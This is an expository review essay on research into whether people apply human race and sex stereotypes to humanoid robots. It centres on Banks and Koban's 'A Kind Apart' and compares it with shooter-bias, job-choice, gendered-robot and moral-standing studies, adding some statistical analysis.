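# Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban's "A Kind Apart": do people apply human race and sex stereotypes to humanoid robots?

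## What the study asked and what it found

A humanoid social robot has a roughly human shape and is built to interact with people. Its designers choose its face, voice, name and surface colour, any of which can bring a human group to mind. In *A Kind Apart*, Banks and Koban (2022) asked whether people then apply their stereotypes of that group to the robot, such as judging a dark-skinned robot by their beliefs about dark-skinned people, or a robot with female traits by their beliefs about women. Skin tone and male or female traits made little difference, and people seemed to judge the robot as a robot.

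Jaime Banks, of Syracuse University, studies how people judge the minds, morals and trustworthiness of humanoid robots. Kevin Koban often writes with her. They also wrote *The Observant Android* with Brad Haggadone. That paper examines whether having a robot in the room changes how people perform, as having a human onlooker can. Like "A Kind Apart", it found a limited effect.

### Stereotypes, and why they might reach machines

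People sort one another into groups quickly and mostly without meaning to. Psychologists call this social categorisation, and the groups (women, teenagers, Germans, surgeons) social categories. A stereotype is a belief about what members of a category are like, which someone applies to an individual because they belong to it. Seaborn (2024), writing about bias and humanlike robots, gives the everyday example "women love chocolate", which someone might apply to a particular woman regardless of her own tastes.

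The stereotype content model, a leading theory, holds that most stereotypes vary along the same two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth is how friendly a group's intentions seem, and competence is how able the group seems to act on them. A group can score high on one and low on the other. For example, people often stereotype the old as kind but not very capable, and the rich as capable but cold.

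Sex stereotypes fit this scheme closely. In the psychological literature, as summarised in *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads* (2021), the stereotypical woman is kind, caring, friendly, obedient and intuitive, which puts her high on warmth, while the male stereotype leans towards competence. People also tend to think warmth more desirable in women and competence more desirable in men, so the stereotypes include beliefs about how each sex should be as well as how it is. Race stereotypes involve the same two dimensions. According to *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* (2025), people rate both professions and social groups on warmth and competence, and the overlap leads them to expect certain races to suit certain jobs.

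The reason to think any of this might apply to a machine comes from a line of research called "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass and his colleagues began in the 1990s. *How Can I Help You?* summarizes the central claim in a review of the gendering of conversational agents: people react to computers much as they react to other people when the computers offer social cues such as a voice, a gesture or an apparent gender. Nass's group found, for instance, that pitch alone was enough for people to associate a high-pitched synthetic voice with a "female" computer and a low-pitched one with a "male" computer. A humanoid robot can have a face, a body and a skin tone as well as a voice, so if the theory holds for computers, it should hold at least as well for robots.

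According to *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception*, people categorise robots by social characteristics, as they do humans, and then apply to the robot whatever attributes they associate with the category. Several experiments support this carry-over view, but *A Kind Apart* is one of the studies that provide evidence against it. The rival robot-category view is that people judge a robot mainly by their beliefs about robots, whatever human cues it has.

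The carry-over view requires that a person notice a cue, that the cue call up a human category, and that the stereotype attached to that category then shape what the person thinks of the robot. In Barfield's (2024) *The Role of Name, Origin, and Voice Accent*, a small humanoid robot called Misty II spoke in a male or female voice with a Chinese, American or Mexican accent, and had a matching name and place of origin. The American participants identified the intended gender and ethnicity with high accuracy. This is evidence for the first two steps but not the third, because someone can recognise a voice as female without thinking the robot kind or obedient. *A Kind Apart* examines the third step.

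### Sex, gender and race in a machine

Banks and Koban's title refers to "sex" stereotypes, while much of the related research refers to "gender". Sparrow, Horn and Eyssel (2023) set out the usual distinction in *Do Robots Have Sex?*. Sex is biological, and an organism is male or female according to which type it resembles, where the types are defined by their role in reproduction. Gender depends on whether a society's norms class behaviour as masculine or feminine, so it can vary between societies and situations, and a man who consistently behaves in a feminine way is still male.

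The distinction between sex and gender is contested. Some critics think gender norms track real differences between the sexes more closely than the distinction allows. Others dispute the evidence that humans come in just two sexes, or object to any single definition of what it is to have a sex. The criticism that matters most for robots follows the philosopher Judith Butler. In daily life, people judge whether someone is male or female by how they look, talk and act, without knowing their chromosomes or hormones. On this view, sex is as much a social construction as gender.

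Sparrow and colleagues think it is too hasty to conclude that a robot has at most a gender, and not a sex, because it has no biology. An individual doesn't need to be able to reproduce to have a sex, since infertile men and infant girls have one. People already say that robots have "eyes" and "hands", which sound just as biological. And if being male or female is a matter of other people acknowledging you as such, a robot could be male or female.

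An experiment on stereotypes can leave most of that open, because it is about which category people put the robot in, not which one it truly belongs to. But researchers still have to decide how to word the questions. Sparrow and colleagues warn that participants may answer a question about gender in terms of sex, or the other way round, and that no ready pair of English words (male and female, masculine and feminine) reliably picks out one of them. Adding a third option can steer the answers, and researchers then have to separate participants who mean that the robot is neither male nor female from those who mean that such terms don't apply to it at all. This distinction is important to the robot-category view, since a person who thinks robots are a kind of their own would presumably want to give the second answer.

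Skin tone is a visual cue that suggests race. Ethnicity, in Barfield's working definition, is a sense of belonging with people who share a cultural background or descent, and a robot can signal it through accent, name or stated origin without looking any different. A finding about skin tone therefore doesn't show what effect a Mexican accent would have.

### Scant influence

The experiment compared reactions to a humanoid robot with dark or light skin tones and with stereotypically male or female traits. If people apply human stereotypes to robots, their reactions should have shifted with these cues in the directions those stereotypes predict. Both kinds of cue had "scant influence" on how participants stereotyped the robot, according to Banks and Koban. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* quotes that phrase, but its summary of the study gives no sample size or effect sizes.

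The word "scant" and the subtitle's phrase "limited application" both allow for some stereotyping of the robots, so it would be a mistake to treat the result as zero without knowing the magnitudes. The result also doesn't show that the participants were free of prejudice, because someone can hold strong racial stereotypes about people and not extend them to a machine.

In Banks and Koban's account, participants seemed instead to stereotype the robot as a robot, placing it in a category of "nonhuman agent", meaning roughly a thing that acts but isn't a person. For example, a participant who believes that robots are capable but cold will expect this of a new robot before it has done anything, whether it is dark or light, male-looking or female-looking. The participant may see the human cues clearly, but the cues have little effect because the participant has already formed expectations based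 on the robot's category.

I find it natural to separate the two claims, because they need different evidence.

If judgments of a robot hold steady when its skin tone and sex cues vary, those cues matter little, but this alone doesn't show that a robot stereotype is the reason. Participants might have missed the cues, taken the skin tone for a paint colour, or judged the robot on its conduct. The "nonhuman agent" reading would be better supported if people's beliefs about robots in general predicted what they think of this one.

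A comparison with humans would help too, though the right control is hard to choose in this field. Sparrow and colleagues ask whether a robot should be compared with another robot that has different features, or with a person or object that has the same features but isn't a robot. Comparing two robots can show whether a cue matters among robots, but a human with the same cue, in the same task, is needed to show that the cue triggers the stereotype at all.

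## The case that human stereotypes carry over to robots

In the best-known experiment supporting the carry-over view, Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues (*Robots and racism*, 2018) showed people pictures of dark and light robots and of Black and white men in the same task. They found the same racial bias towards the robots as towards the men. Participants had less than a second to respond to each picture, which left them little time to hide or correct for a prejudice.

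### The shooter bias task

The psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues designed the task after New York police fired about 40 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man who was reaching for his wallet. Correll wondered whether the police would have mistaken the wallet for a gun if Diallo had been white, as the social psychologist Kumar Yogeeswaran told Bartneck (2019) in the podcast episode *Robots and Racism*.

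The participant plays a police officer. Timings vary, but in the version that Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, used, each trial went like this:

1. The participant looks at a fixation mark for half a second.
2. Between one and four empty backgrounds appear for a random time, so the participant can't predict when the target will come.
3. A figure appears for 850 milliseconds, holding either a gun or something harmless, such as a soda can or a remote control.
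4. The participant presses a key to shoot or not to shoot.
5. The screen shows for two seconds how the participant did.

Over many trials, the researchers vary the figure's race and the object separately, and compare reaction times and errors. Shooter bias means that people are faster to shoot an armed Black man than an armed white man, and faster to hold fire on an unarmed white man than on an unarmed Black man. This differs from reacting faster to light figures in general, which would make someone faster both to shoot them and to hold fire on them.

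Addison and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 42 studies that supports a general bias of this kind towards human targets. Black Americans show it about as much as white Americans do. This suggests that the task picks up the widely known stereotype that Black men are dangerous, and not only personal dislike.

### Dark and light robots as targets

In the 2018 experiments, half the pictures came from Correll's original study. The other half showed Nao, a small humanoid robot that is normally white plastic, recoloured with the skin tones of Black and white people. The American participants, whatever their race, showed shooter bias towards the robots as well as the men.

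The researchers also asked participants which race each robot had. Bartneck told Ackerman (2018), in *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors*, that only 11% chose "Does Not Apply", although it was the first option. Bartneck accepted that asking the question suggests a robot can have a race, but thought the reaction times avoided this problem.

Critics replied that the experiment had primed participants by showing them human targets and asking them about Black and white Americans before the task. Addison and colleagues therefore ran the task with robots only, and asked about the robots' race at the end. The 106 participants still showed half of the usual pattern of bias, taking longer to hold fire on an unarmed dark robot than on an unarmed light one. The difference was 5 milliseconds in one block of trials and 8 in the other, on reaction times of a little over 600 milliseconds.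 They did not show the other half, as they were no faster to shoot an armed dark robot than an armed light one, and their errors showed no bias.

It is also unclear which stereotype participants applied. Most gave the robots a race, but only 47% called the dark robot Black, and 21% called it Latino.

In a separate experiment with 312 participants, Addison and colleagues added a brown robot and two other models, InMoov and Robosapien. Each participant saw one model in all three colours. Overall, the bias was no longer statistically significant, and there was no sign of it for Nao. The bias did not disappear entirely, though, because participants still took longer to hold fire on the dark Robosapien than on the brown or light one.

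Yogeeswaran offered several possible explanations. People may compare the robots with one another and see the dark one differently when a brown one is present. The brown robot may bring to mind several groups with conflicting stereotypes, since participants disagreed about its race. Or the variety may make group membership seem less relevant.

I don't think the result fits the carry-over view well. In an earlier study with human targets, people kept their bias against Black men even when the task included Latino and Asian men. If people responded to robots just as they respond to humans, adding a brown robot shouldn't have made much difference. But Addison and colleagues compared two experiments with different participants and different pictures, so the brown robot may not be what removed the bias.

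An average can also hide stereotyping by some participants. Friederike Eyssel, a psychologist who worked on the 2018 study, described one of her earlier experiments to Bartneck. White Americans rated a lighter or darker robot's ability to plan and feel, and on average they rated the two robots alike. But participants with strong anti-Black attitudes rated the darker robot differently from participants with weak ones. If Eyssel's team had not measured prejudice, they would have concluded that the robot's colour had no effect.

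### Choosing a robot for a job

A hospital or a school might really have to choose a robot for a job, whereas few people will ever have to decide in under a second whether to shoot one. In the first of two experiments in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, 421 Americans chose robots for a construction site, a hospital, home tutoring and a sports field. The sample had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and white participants.

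For each workplace, participants read a description that didn't mention race, saw a picture with no people in it, and picked one of six robots that differed only in colour. The researchers took four of the colours from photographs of human faces and added silver and teal as colours that don't suggest a race. The shares of participants who chose each colour were:

| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal |
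|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction site | 8.8% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| Hospital | 27.9% | 15.0% | 7.6% | 4.3% | 21.5% | 23.6% |
| Home tutoring | 23.5% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% | 24.5% | 30.6% |
| Sports field | 8.1% | 8.1% | 15.2% | 20.0% | 24.5% | 24.2% |

Participants chose the light robot more than three times as often for the hospital as for the construction site, and chose the dark robot more than four times as often for the construction site as for the hospital. These choices match common American stereotypes about who does professional and physical work. Favouritism towards one's own group doesn't explain them well, because white participants were the least likely to pick the light robot for the hospital (17%) and Asian participants the most likely (38%).

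In every workplace, people chose silver or teal rather than a skin tone between 45% and 55% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. This is what one might expect if they think a robot should look like a robot. The hospital was the only workplace where people chose a skin tone, light, more often than either silver or teal. The pattern among the skin tones remains, but it describes only about half of the choices.

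The robots also came in five shapes, from machines without limbs to robots with a full human outline, and each participant saw only one shape. The researchers expected the link between job and skin tone to be stronger for the more human-like shapes, but found no statistical support for this. This is a problem for the view that human stereotypes carry over to robots, because if people treat a brown machine without limbs much as they treat a brown robot with a human body, they may be responding to colour rather than race.

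In the second experiment, 617 new participants saw the same workplaces with a human worker in the picture. Half the time the worker fitted a stereotype: a Latino construction worker, a white hospital worker, an Asian tutor or a Black athlete. The other pictures showed workers who didn't, such as a white construction worker or an Asian athlete. Participants chose the dark robot for the sports field more often after seeing a Black athlete than after an Asian one. They also chose darker robots for construction more often after seeing a Latino worker than after a white one, though seeing the white worker didn't make them choose light robots more often.

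The most quoted result from this experiment is that the odds of choosing a robot that matched the worker's skin tone were 5.93 times as high when the worker fitted the stereotype as when the worker didn't. Scientific American mistakenly described this as a comparison with the people who had seen no workers. He, Zhang and Barfield (2026), who ran both experiments, give the percentages in *Why That Robot?*: 19.2% of choices matched a stereotypical worker, and 6.9% matched an untypical one.

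Much of that gap also appeared in the experiment without people in the pictures. Participants there chose the stereotypical colours (brown for construction, light for the hospital, medium for tutoring, dark for sport) about 17% of the time on average, and the colours that would have matched the untypical workers about 8% of the time. The human workers therefore seem to have strengthened the existing associations a little, and the sixfold figure mostly reflects those associations.

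### The reasons people gave

Participants in both experiments also wrote down why they chose each robot. To categorize the 4,146 answers, He and colleagues used a language model that had agreed with human coders on 83% of a test sample. Of the answers, 52% were practical and another 22% were about feelings, for example that a robot looked friendly or calming. Only 48 answers (1.2%) openly mentioned social identity. One participant, for instance, justified choosing a dark robot for the sports field by citing the number of athletes who are Black.

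The researchers suspect that the practical reasons people give often hide a bias they don't notice in themselves. Participants said they chose dark robots for construction because they would hide dirt, and light ones for the hospital because they looked sterile. The mix of reasons barely changed when human workers appeared in the pictures. The researchers acknowledge that the hidden bias is an inference, since they had only written answers and no direct measure of motive.

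Alternatively, many of these people may have meant what they wrote. Dirt shows on white surfaces, and someone might choose a white trolley for a hospital for the same reason. An experiment with trolleys in the same six colours would help separate the two explanations. The practical explanation works less well for the sports field, where participants described dark robots as athletic. Athleticism is a stereotype of Black people, not an obvious property of a dark surface.

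Some participants objected to giving a robot any human skin tone, or wanted it to look neutral. These answers rose from 2.5% for the least human-like shape to 10.6% for the most human-like. At least some people seem to see race in a robot with a human body, and choose silver or teal to avoid it.

### Male and female robots

A robot's hair length can be enough to bring out sex stereotypes. Eyssel and Frank Hegel, then at the University of Bielefeld, asked 60 students, half of them women, to look at images of robot heads and consider what the robots might be used for, according to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*. One robot had short hair and the other long hair. The study's abstract, quoted in Mind Hacks' *sexism affects robots* (2012), reports that the students judged the short-haired "male" robot to be more agentic (roughly, assertive and able to get things done)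 and the long-haired "female" robot to be more communal (caring and sociable). The students also thought the male robot better suited to technical repairs and guarding a house, and the female robot better suited to housework and care.

This is direct evidence that a cue can change what people think a robot is like, not only how they categorize it. But the students had little to judge by except a picture of the robot and its hairstyle. People who had seen a robot at work would have other grounds for judging it.

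In *Gender role stereotypes at work in humanoid robots*, Parlangeli, Palmitesta and colleagues (2022) measured stereotypes about humans and judgments of robots in the same people, which few other studies had done. First, 240 Italians rated how far each of eight roles should belong to a man or a woman. Four roles were stereotypically male (mowing the lawn, shovelling snow, driving and working as a bodyguard) and four were stereotypically female (decorating the house, preparing meals, teaching and staying home with a sick child). Each participant then rated, from 1 to 5, how well one male and one female robot would suit each role. The study used eight existing robots, four that people generally see as male and four that they see as female.

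The more feminine a participant thought a role was, the less suitable they found the male robot and the more suitable they found the female one. For each point a role moved towards "a woman's role", the male robot's rating fell by about 0.36 points and the female robot's rose by about 0.17. So the stereotypes carried over, but more weakly for female robots.

The effect appeared for male robots whether or not they looked very human, but for female robots only when they did. Only one of the four female robots looked very human, a realistic android called Nadine. The other three looked much more like machines. Parlangeli and colleagues suggest that people think of robots as male by default, so a robot needs strong cues before people treat it as female. That is plausible, but one such robot isn't enough to confirm it. The participants had also just answered questions about men's and women's roles,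 which may have primed them to think about the robots in those terms.

### Sparrow's dilemma for designers

If people do see race in robots, what colour should a robot be? The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a co-author of the 2018 shooter study, thinks that designers have no good answer as long as they build robots that people place in a race. Sparrow (2019), in *Robotics has a race problem*, relies on four premises:

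- People attribute race to humanoid robots.
- Most humanoid robots have white surfaces, and people are likely to see them as White.
- Humanoid robots represent people, and designers build them to serve and obey.
- Representing Black or Brown people as slaves or servants is especially wrong, given the history of slavery.

To support the second premise, Sparrow counted the colours of 125 humanoid robots in a database of robot images. Ninety were entirely or mostly white, and only three were mainly black or brown. If people see the white robots as White, then designers are treating a White body as the standard human body and leaving everyone else out. This exposes them to a charge of racism even if they only wanted their robots to look futuristic.

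The third and fourth premises count against the obvious remedy, which is to build robots in a range of skin tones. A dark-skinned robot that fetches and cleans on command represents a Black or Brown servant. The association is old. "Robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and in 1930 the American company Westinghouse built "Rastus", a robot with black rubber skin that it displayed as a caricature of a Black servant.

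Sparrow proposes building robots to which people would struggle to attribute a race, either by making them blue or green or by giving them a much less human shape. The popularity of silver and teal in He and colleagues' experiments suggests that many people would accept such colours. Sparrow is less sure that the colours would stop people from attributing race, because people might still see a silver robot as White, or see any robot in a servant's role as Black or Brown.

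The whole argument depends on the first premise. Sparrow (2019) claims in *Do robots have race?* that race is a social relation, so a robot has a race if people identify it as having one and respond to it accordingly. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Sparrow allows that people might name a robot's race when asked and then treat it no differently.

Banks and Koban's finding that skin tone had little influence on stereotyping counts against the part of this premise about how people respond. It doesn't resolve the dilemma, because someone could see a dark-skinned robot butler as a representation of a Black servant, and object to it, without thinking the robot any less friendly or capable than a white one. To escape the charge about servants, designers would need people not to see race in the robot at all.

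## The case that robots are judged as robots, and why results differ

Other researchers besides Banks and Koban have changed a robot's colour or apparent sex and seen little change in how people judged it. These results suggest that human cues matter little, but fewer studies have examined whether beliefs about robots shape the judgment instead.

### Anger in a black or white robot

A familiar American stereotype is that Black people are angry. If people apply it to robots, they should see more anger in a black robot than in a white one that makes the same gesture. Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, showed 98 people videos of a white Darwin-Mini, a humanoid robot about 27 centimetres tall, and showed 100 others videos of a black one. The robot pumped its arms up and down or punched its fists together to show anger, and swayed its hips or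 made a clapping motion to show happiness. Participants named the emotion and rated its intensity from 1 to 5.

Participants recognised the angry gestures 64% of the time in the black robot and 59% of the time in the white one, and the happy gestures about half the time in both. Those who recognised the anger rated it 4.17 in the black robot and 4.01 in the white one. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that people judge robots by function unless something has primed them with human stereotypes.

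People rely on stereotypes most when behaviour is ambiguous, and participants misread these gestures often enough that stereotypes could easily have influenced their judgments. This makes the result more informative than it would be with obvious gestures. But both differences for anger are in the direction the stereotype predicts, and the researchers didn't ask whether participants saw the black robot as Black.

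### Male and female robots again

There is more research on gender. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022) reviewed 35 papers, with 3,902 participants, that compared male and female versions of the same humanoid robot. It concluded that a robot's gender doesn't affect how much people like or accept it, and that gender has its strongest effect on stereotyping. The review as a whole therefore only partly supports the robot-category view, though two of the 35 papers support it more fully.

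In Rea, Wang and Young's *Check Your Stereotypes at the Door* (2015), 39 people met a Nao robot in person, and the male and female versions differed only in their pronouns. The researchers tested for several stereotypes, such as the belief that female robots suit household work, and found no support for many of them. They suggested that any such effects may be small. But a pronoun is a weak cue, and 39 people is a small sample.

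The other study, *Why Should We Gender?* (2020), used stronger cues. De'Aira Bryant, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard had 150 people watch a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot that introduced itself with a male, female or neutral voice, and then judge how well it would do various jobs. Howard's group ran a similar second study, and Georgia Tech's *People Think Robots Are Pretty Incompetent and Not Funny, New Study Says* describes the results of both. Participants readily gave the robots a gender, even when the voice was neutral, but their judgments of male and female robots didn't differ significantly for any job. The researchers saw only slight gaps, such as a small preference for a male robot to deliver packages.

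Participants did have firm opinions about robots. They thought robots would make good package deliverers and receptionists but poor nurses, nannies, therapists, firefighters and surgeons, and terrible comedians. Howard wondered whether this bias was strong enough to override any gender bias.

This is close to what Banks and Koban propose, and they offer some evidence of what the robot stereotype contains. Part of the result could also come from how the ratings are distributed. If people expect every robot to be a bad nanny, their ratings bunch at the bottom of the scale, where a female robot can't score much better than a male one. This doesn't explain the ratings for receptionists, a stereotypically female job that people thought robots would do well, although ratings can also bunch at the top of a scale.

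A larger experiment at the University of Siena used faces on a screen instead of robots. Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The design of neutrality*, told 359 people (120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people) that they were giving feedback on a prototype virtual assistant. Each participant rated nine computer-generated faces (three masculine, three feminine and three neutral). The questions measured agency (such as whether the avatar could lead or make important decisions) and communion (such as whether it could show affection or be kind). The researchers expected the feminine faces to score lower on agency and higher on communion. The gender of the face had no significant effect on agency, communion, how much participants liked the avatar or how much they wanted to interact with it.

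The raters' own gender mattered far more. Non-binary participants rated the avatars' agency at 3.26 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.41 for women and 4.52 for men, regardless of the kind of face.

Reina and colleagues suspect that their cues were too subtle, because the faces had no stereotypical hair, make-up or clothes. Parlangeli had earlier led the Italian study in which people did apply stereotypes about men's and women's roles to robots, so differences in laboratory practice are unlikely to explain the conflicting results. Participants in the earlier study judged robots for jobs already associated with a gender, such as shovelling snow, while those in the later study judged a bare face.

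### Robots as a group of their own

If people have a stereotype of robots, they should also treat robots as a group. In *Of robots and robotkind*, Haggadone, Banks and Koban (2021) applied a theory about human groups to robots. The theory holds that controlled contact with members of another group reduces bad feeling towards it. Participants interacted with either a person or a large humanoid robot. The researchers measured social distance (roughly, how close a relationship someone would accept with a member of a group) before and after the interaction. They concluded that "robotkind" is a social group distinct from humankind, and that meeting one robot can override a prejudice against robots in general.

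The robot-category view depends on the first conclusion. The second limits that view, because a person who has spent time with a robot may stop judging it by the category. Dufour (2016) found a similar effect when 121 people judged how a male or female robot could be used for light and heavy work in car repair. Technical information about what the robot could do led them to rely more on its own characteristics and less on stereotypes. So when human cues have no effect, people may be applying a robot stereotype, or they may be judging that particular robot.

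### Recognising a cue and acting on it

Some of the apparent conflict between studies comes from counting recognition as stereotyping. In Barfield's experiment with the Misty II robot, the 48 participants identified the gender of its voice 99.7% of the time. They identified its ethnicity 99% of the time when it was American, 87.5% when it was Chinese and 84% when it was Mexican. But the robot told them its name and where it was built, so the experiment partly tested whether they had listened. Barfield also didn't ask them how warm or competent the robot seemed.

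Bryant and colleagues' participants recognised a robot's gender and still didn't stereotype it by job, as the robot-category view predicts. The Siena result is harder to interpret. Thirty people in an earlier study had rated the same faces as masculine, feminine or neutral, but they had been asked directly about gender. People thinking about a virtual assistant may not notice how masculine or feminine its face looks.

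An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by measuring both whether people recognize a robot's race or sex and whether they stereotype it. Researchers would first ask participants what they think of robots in general. A few weeks later, they would show each participant a robot whose race or sex cues vary randomly in strength. Participants would rate the robot's warmth and competence, then say what race or sex it has, if any, with a separate option for "such terms don't apply to robots". If the carry-over view is right, stronger cues should increase both recognition and stereotyping. If the robot-category view is right, stronger cues should increase recognition without changing the ratings, and participants' earlier opinions of robots should predict those ratings.

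### Does the effect need priming?

Ogunyale and colleagues were among the critics who blamed priming for the racial bias in the 2018 shooter experiment. Addison and colleagues replied by running a robots-only version, which still produced half of the usual pattern. That result counts against the claim that people never stereotype robots by race unless primed. It doesn't show how much of the original effect came from priming, because nobody randomly assigned participants to primed and unprimed versions of the same task.

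Ogunyale and colleagues had no primed group either. They compared their result with that of a study that used different robots and measured reaction times instead of judgments of emotion. They also asked participants for their ethnicity and gender before showing the videos. These questions could have primed participants by the researchers' own argument, since they cite research in which reminding women of their female identity changed their attitudes to maths. Addison and colleagues also began with demographic questions, including one about race.

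A simple experiment could test this objection but has not been run, though Ogunyale and colleagues proposed a version of it as their next step. All participants would judge the same robots on the same scale, but a random half would first see photographs of people or answer questions about race. All the demographic questions would come last. If the bias appeared only in the primed half, the objection would be right.

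Even then, the objection would matter less outside the laboratory, because an effect that needs priming could still be common where people and robots work side by side. A hospital robot works among nurses, porters and doctors, and seeing them may prime patients all day. The second experiment in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice* roughly imitated this by putting human workers in the pictures.

### Choosing a colour and rating a robot

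Participants who pick one of six robots that differ only in colour have to go by colour, while those who rate a single robot can draw on its shape, its voice, what it does and everything they believe about robots. Picking is much better than rating at revealing a small preference. Suppose everyone thought a light robot was better suited to a hospital than a dark one by a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. They would all pick the light one if they had to choose between the two. But if two groups each rated one robot, the difference would be too small to detect amid the ordinary variation between people.

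Both kinds of result may therefore be right. Colour could have little effect on how people rate a robot and still decide which one they order from a catalogue. Choices are the more relevant measure for a hospital buying a robot, while ratings are more relevant for a patient who meets it.

Comparison alone doesn't always produce a bias, however. The Siena participants saw masculine, feminine and neutral faces one after another and still rated them alike. The question also matters, because asking who should guard a house or look after a child brings up a role that already has a stereotype, whereas asking whether a robot seems kind does not. To find out which difference matters, researchers could randomly assign people to choose among several robots, rate all of them, or rate just one, and ask half of each group about jobs and the other half about traits.

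### Pictures, encounters and countries

Lionel Obadia, a cultural anthropologist at the University of Lyon 2, doubts that the laboratory findings on race will hold when people interact with real robots. Obadia has watched such interactions in ordinary settings in Europe and Asia, and told Scientific American that race had not emerged as a significant factor there. Obadia considers racism "much more a human problem rather than a robotic one," and objects that American ideas about race dominate the debate and that results from American participants don't necessarily hold elsewhere.

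The objection about pictures applies to both sides. Ogunyale and colleagues found no significant bias with online videos, while Addison and colleagues found some with online images. In research on gender, about two thirds of the papers in Perugia and Lisy's review used a physical robot. Results from such studies also differ, but a robot's physical presence doesn't eliminate stereotyping. Rea and colleagues' participants met a real robot and showed little stereotyping. But in *When stereotypes meet robots*, a laboratory experiment in Singapore by Tay, Jung and Park (2014), 164 people met a robot that acted as either a security guard or a healthcare assistant, and they preferred the robot whose gender matched the stereotype for its job.

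Fieldwork can also miss bias. Most humanoid robots are white, so observers rarely see whether people treat a dark one differently. They wouldn't notice a delay of a few milliseconds, or a preference that appears only when someone counts hundreds of choices. Obadia's observations are therefore better evidence against open hostility than against a mild bias.

Obadia is surely right that the content of racial stereotypes varies between countries. The association between Latino people and construction work, for example, is specific to a particular labour market. But people outside the United States also show some kind of group bias towards robots. Barfield describes an experiment by Friederike Eyssel and Dieta Kuchenbrandt in which German participants preferred a robot they believed was German to one they believed was Turkish. In another German study that Barfield cites, people thought a robot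 more competent when it spoke standard German than when it spoke a regional variety. Neither study varied skin tone, so we can't infer from them whether a dark robot would fare worse in Germany.

A field experiment could address both of Obadia's points. Researchers would first measure local stereotypes about people in several countries and use them to make a separate prediction for each country. They would then put the same robot at hospital reception desks in those countries, change its outer shell from day to day, and record how many visitors approach it, how long they talk to it and whether they follow its directions.

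### How much a null result can rule out

When a study finds no significant difference between two robots, the true difference may be zero, or the study may have been too small to detect it. Statistical power is the chance that a study will find an effect of a given size if it exists. For two equal groups of *n* people and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

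(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 100 people in each group, this gives 2.8 × 0.141, or about 0.4 standard deviations.

Ogunyale and colleagues' groups were almost exactly this size. Their participants' ratings of anger had a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, so the study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. They found a gap of 0.16 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If that is the true size of the bias, a study with 100 people in each group would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the figures they report, runs from 0.03 points less anger in the black robot to 0.35 points more. Their result is therefore compatible with both no bias and a moderate bias.

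Rea and colleagues' study was much smaller. If about 20 people met each version of the robot, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large for an effect of stereotypes, and a lower chance of detecting smaller differences.

The Siena experiment used only three faces of each kind, which limits its results even though 359 people each rated every face. A feminine face might seem kind because it is feminine or because of its particular smile. Researchers would need more faces to tell these apart, because adding participants doesn't help.

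Low power can also make results differ between studies even when the true effect is the same in all of them. Suppose the true bias is always 0.2 standard deviations. Out of ten studies with 100 people in each group, about three would find a significant bias. Those three would also tend to overestimate it, because with groups of that size only a gap of nearly 0.3 standard deviations or more counts as significant.

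Banks and Koban's phrase "scant influence" describes the size of an effect, so supporting it requires a narrow confidence interval around a small effect. A non-significant test alone wouldn't be enough. Researchers can test whether a bias is negligible with an equivalence test. They decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then test whether the true difference is smaller. To rule out a bias of a fifth of a standard deviation or more in either direction, with 80% power when there is no bias, they would need about 430 people in each group.

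## What a separate category would mean for moral standing

Moral standing has two sides. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and a moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a patient, since people can wrong it but nobody blames it for what it does, and a hammer is neither. A "nonhuman agent" in Banks and Koban's sense needn't be a moral agent or a moral patient, so their finding about stereotypes doesn't settle the matter. To get from a separate category to moral standing, someone would need an argument like this:

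1. People place robots in a social category of their own.
2. A social category carries expectations about its members' minds and about how to treat them.
3. What people expect of robots differs both from what they expect of people and from what they expect of tools.

If all three premises are true, people give robots a moral standing of their own kind, which is neither a person's nor a tool's.

### Robots, technologies and things in between

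The psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues have defended a strong version of the first premise since 2002. According to their "new ontological category" hypothesis, people credit humanlike machines with a mix of mental, social and moral features that they don't find together in any familiar kind of thing.

Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, tested this idea with a humanoid robot called Robovie. In the last of four studies, 48 adults watched a video in which Robovie helped a man design a rock garden. Gary told half of them that Robovie produced its own speech, movement and gaze, and the other half that a person was controlling it remotely. Participants then said whether Robovie was more like a living being, a technology or something in between.

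Nobody chose "living being". Among those who thought Robovie acted by itself, 54% called it a technology and 46% something in between. Among those who thought a person controlled it, the figures were 75% and 25%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

About half of the people who saw Robovie at its most independent still put it in the same broad category as a phone. They may still have beliefs about robots that they don't have about phones, because robots could be a smaller category within that broad one. But Haggadone, Banks and Koban found their evidence for a separate "robotkind" by comparing robots with people. That evidence supports a boundary between robots and humans, but it doesn't show whether people also separate robots from other machines.

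### What people expect of a robot's mind

Someone can think that a robot feels things without being willing to say that it has a mind. So Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, distinguish mind perception (judging what mental capacities a robot has) from mind ascription (explicitly saying that it has a mind). They reanalysed six studies with 967 participants in total and found that the more people thought a humanoid robot could feel, the more they tended to say it had a mind. This link was moderate and held across different situations.

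If people hold a fixed set of expectations about robots as a category, their judgments of a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness might rise and fall together. In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks (2024) tested this in three studies of first encounters with a human-sized robot called Ray.

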